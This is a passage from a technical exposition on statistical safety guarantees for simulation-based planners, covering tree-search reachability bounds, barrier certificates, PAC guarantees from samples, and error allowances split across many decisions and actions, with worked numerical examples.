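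The algorithm had 30 minutes on each of 16 models. With only p_min and samples, the gap between the bounds fell below 0.1 on six models and stayed at 1 on five. When the algorithm was also given the number of possible outcomes of each action, the gap fell below 0.1 on all 16. With this count, the algorithm can determine when it has sampled every outcome, so it no longer has to allow for an unknown one.

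With an explicit model, tree search can produce bounds without statistical error. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm that keeps, for each state, a lower and an upper bound on the highest probability with which any policy reaches a target. If the target is a failure state, the upper bound limits the risk of every policy. The bounds start at 0 and 1. After each simulation, the algorithm recalculates them along the path using the true transition probabilities, and it stops when the gap at the root is small enough. Simulations only determine which states the algorithm examines next, so a rare branch keeps its upper bound of 1 until the algorithm examines it.

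If two states lead to each other, each can keep the other's upper bound at 1 forever, even when the true probability is 0.5. The program therefore merges the states in such a loop into one.

The tree helps when failure requires several unlikely events in a row. In one example, a protocol fails after three consecutive failed messages, and any success returns it to the start. Almost every simulation from the start eventually reaches the failure state, but each can take a very long time because the run keeps returning to the start. The tree includes the failure state after only three rounds of growth. On a larger model of this kind, with 24 million states, the best combination of tree search and bounds explored fewer than 2,000 states and finished in about 2 seconds. An established method that relied on simulations from the start did not finish within the 10-minute limit. The tree-based approach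 requires the transition probabilities, which a black-box simulator doesn't provide.

### A limit on the risk per step

A designer who can't examine the steps after the cutoff may still know something about them. Suppose that at every step the probability of a severe loss is at most h, and the loss is at most L. The expected discounted loss at step t is then at most γ^t · h · L, and adding these up from step D onwards gives

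γ^D · h · L/(1 − γ)

With h = 10^−6, L = 1,000,000, γ = 0.95 and D = 90, the planner omits an expected loss of at most 0.2. The general tail bound, which uses only the size of the loss, is 198,000. An action that leads by 5 over the first 90 steps is therefore safe to choose, provided that the only rewards after the cutoff are severe losses.

The limit h has to hold at each later step, whatever the agent does before then. It fails in the fast and slow problem because the loss at step 100 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. With h = 0.001, the formula gives 198, which is too large to show which action is better.

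Showing that h is small takes many steps. If every step carried the same independent risk, it would take 3 million steps without a catastrophe to show that h is below 1 in a million. But machines wear out, and a fault may need time to develop, so early steps without a catastrophe are weak evidence about later ones.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can limit the probability of failure at any time without simulating any runs. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* describes the method for systems that change continuously. The version for separate steps uses a function B that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

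- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the average of B over the possible next states is no higher than its present value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from a starting state x₀ is then at most B(x₀).

To prove this, we freeze the process as soon as it enters an unsafe state. By the third condition, the average of B never rises, so after N steps it is still at most B(x₀). B is at least 1 in runs that have failed by then and at least 0 in the others, so its average is at least the probability of failure within N steps. That probability is therefore at most B(x₀). This holds for every N, so the probability of ever failing is also at most B(x₀). Mathematicians call a quantity that doesn't rise on average a supermartingale, and this result is a case of Ville's inequality. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time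 Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses the inequality to bound the chance that a controlled system leaves its safe region.

Suppose a robot works beside a cliff. At each step it moves one metre away from the edge with probability 0.6 and one metre towards it with probability 0.4. For a robot x metres from the edge, let B(x) = (2/3)^x. The average of B after one step is

0.6 × (2/3)^(x+1) + 0.4 × (2/3)^(x−1) = (0.4 + 0.6) × (2/3)^x = B(x)

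so B doesn't rise. At the edge it equals 1. A robot that starts 20 metres away therefore has at most a 0.03% chance of ever falling, however long it runs.

For fast, a certificate could assign 0.001 to the moment of choice, 1 to every state with the fault, and 0 to every other state. This certificate meets the conditions and gives the exact probability. But writing it requires knowing that the fault leads to the loss, and checking the third condition requires the probabilities of the next state from every safe state. A black-box simulator provides neither piece of information, though a designer can sometimes derive both from the equations behind it.

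A certificate also bounds the expected loss that the planner misses beyond its cutoff depth D. If the loss L can happen only once and its total probability is at most q, the discounted expected loss beyond D is at most γ^D · q · L. With q = 1 in 10,000 and the usual values of γ, D and L, this bound is 0.99.

### Certificates from samples

*Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) allows the average of a barrier certificate B to rise by up to c per step, and still limits the probability of failure within T steps to B(x₀) + cT. If B(x₀) is 0.0001 and c is 10^−6, the limit is 0.02% for 100 steps and about 1% for 10,000. Beyond a million steps, the limit exceeds 100% and gives no information.

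Estimating the averages from samples leaves the states between the samples unchecked. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes two ways to deal with this. One is to draw independent samples and accept that the certificate may fail for a small share of cases. The other is to use a Lipschitz constant, a known limit on how quickly a function can change between nearby states. A black-box simulator doesn't supply this constant, and a system whose behaviour changes abruptly may not have a useful one.

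Without such knowledge, the available guarantees cover only short horizons. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) consider longer guarantees generally infeasible in this setting, and *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* covers only the next step. Their method shows with high confidence that, from most states in a safe region, the system will probably still be in the region one step later. The agent can apply the guarantee again at every step, but the risks accumulate, and a run could spend its time in the minority of states that the guarantee leaves out.

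Samples can support a claim about the whole future if the designer knows more about the system. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, assume that the designer knows the system's equations and the full range of possible disturbances, but not how likely each disturbance is. They first compute a set of safe states that no disturbance in the range can push the system out of, much like the safe set in a terminal constraint. They then use sampled disturbances to bound the chance that the system fails to reach that set safely within a fixed number of steps. Once inside, the system stays safe forever, so the samples only have to cover the steps before it enters.

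They also proved that if the safe region contains no such inner set, the system will eventually leave the region with probability 1 from every starting state, however well it behaves on average. The proof assumes, among other things, that the safe region is bounded and that the disturbances are independent and can take any value in their range.

### Sampling, tail and simulator error

The difference between an action's real value and the average a planner computes has three parts:

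real value − sample average = (real value − simulator's value) + (simulator's value − simulator's value up to the cutoff) + (simulator's value up to the cutoff − sample average)

The last bracket is the sampling error, which shrinks with more runs or with importance sampling that makes each run more informative. The middle bracket is the tail error. Longer runs reduce it, and a per-step limit or a certificate can bound it. The first bracket is the simulator error, which comes from wrong probabilities and from events the program leaves out.

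Suppose a designer knows that a run can contain at most one severe loss, of at most 1,000,000, and obtains 3 million clean runs of fast with 270 steps each. With 95% confidence, the expected loss within those steps is at most 1. The tail adds at most 1 more. In the simulator, fast is therefore worth at least 5 − 1 − 1 = 3.

That margin would be gone if the real probability of the loss were just 3 in a million higher than the simulated one. More runs would not help, because their average approaches the simulator's value. If the simulator gave the fault a probability of 1 in 10,000 when the true figure was 1 in 1,000, the average of 100-step runs for fast would approach 4.41, while the real value was −0.92. Adding runs would narrow the interval and make the planner more confident in the wrong choice.

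Small errors in the model can matter more over long periods. If the real robot beside the cliff moved away from the edge with probability 0.55 instead of 0.6, its chance of ever falling, starting 20 metres from the edge, would be 1.8%, about 60 times the certified limit. At 0.5, it would be certain to fall eventually.

Only information about the real system reduces this error. If simulated and real probabilities differ by at most η for any event at each step, the failure probabilities over T steps differ by at most T · η. With η = 1 in 100,000, the difference over 100 steps could reach 1 in 1,000, which equals the probability of the fault itself. The rule of three applies again when measuring such small differences for rare events, so if 18,000 clean simulated runs were needed to establish a bound for the program, establishing the same bound for the actual machine takes 18,000 clean runs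 of that machine.

### Repeated decisions

When a planner tests each decision separately, the risk of at least one failure grows with the number of decisions, as does the risk that at least one of its bounds on failure probability is wrong. Keeping the total failure probability to 1% over 10,000 decisions allows about 1 in a million for each, and showing that a decision meets this limit takes about 3 million simulation runs without a failure.

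The confidence level also has to hold for all the decisions together. If each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong and the tests are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 limits is wrong. Wu, Wagner and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier guarantee that used the same error allowance at every stage.

The usual remedy is to divide the allowed chance of error among the limits. To be 95% confident in all m limits, a designer allows each a 0.05/m chance of error, which raises the limit after n runs without a catastrophe from 3/n to ln(m/0.05)/n. For 100 decisions this is 7.6/n, so the test needs about 2.5 times as many runs to reach the same limit. If the number of decisions is unknown, the designer can shrink the allowance for each new decision so that the total never exceeds 0.05. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger halve the allowance for each new phase of their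 algorithm. Halving gives loose limits late in a long series, where the thousandth would be almost 700/n. It would be about 17/n if the allowances shrank with the square of the decision's number.

A designer can also test the whole deployment as one run, without dividing the allowed risk among individual decisions. If 300 simulated deployments of 10,000 decisions each produce no failure, the chance of failure in a deployment is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. The simulated planner still has to make 3 million decisions, each with its own search.

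### Choosing among many actions

Selection weakens a limit in much the same way. A planner with many actions to choose from tends to pick one whose faults happened not to appear in simulation, as with the ten versions of fast. The rule of three is valid for a single action chosen in advance, but not for one the planner chose because its simulations showed no catastrophe.

Dividing the error allowance among the actions corrects this, and for 100 actions the limit is again 7.6/n. Choosing an action with one set of runs and testing only that action with a fresh set often takes fewer runs. The fresh runs played no part in the choice, so the rule of three gives the usual limit of 3/n. If the action fails and the planner tests its second choice, that test needs its own share of the allowance. Otherwise the planner could keep testing until some action passed by luck.
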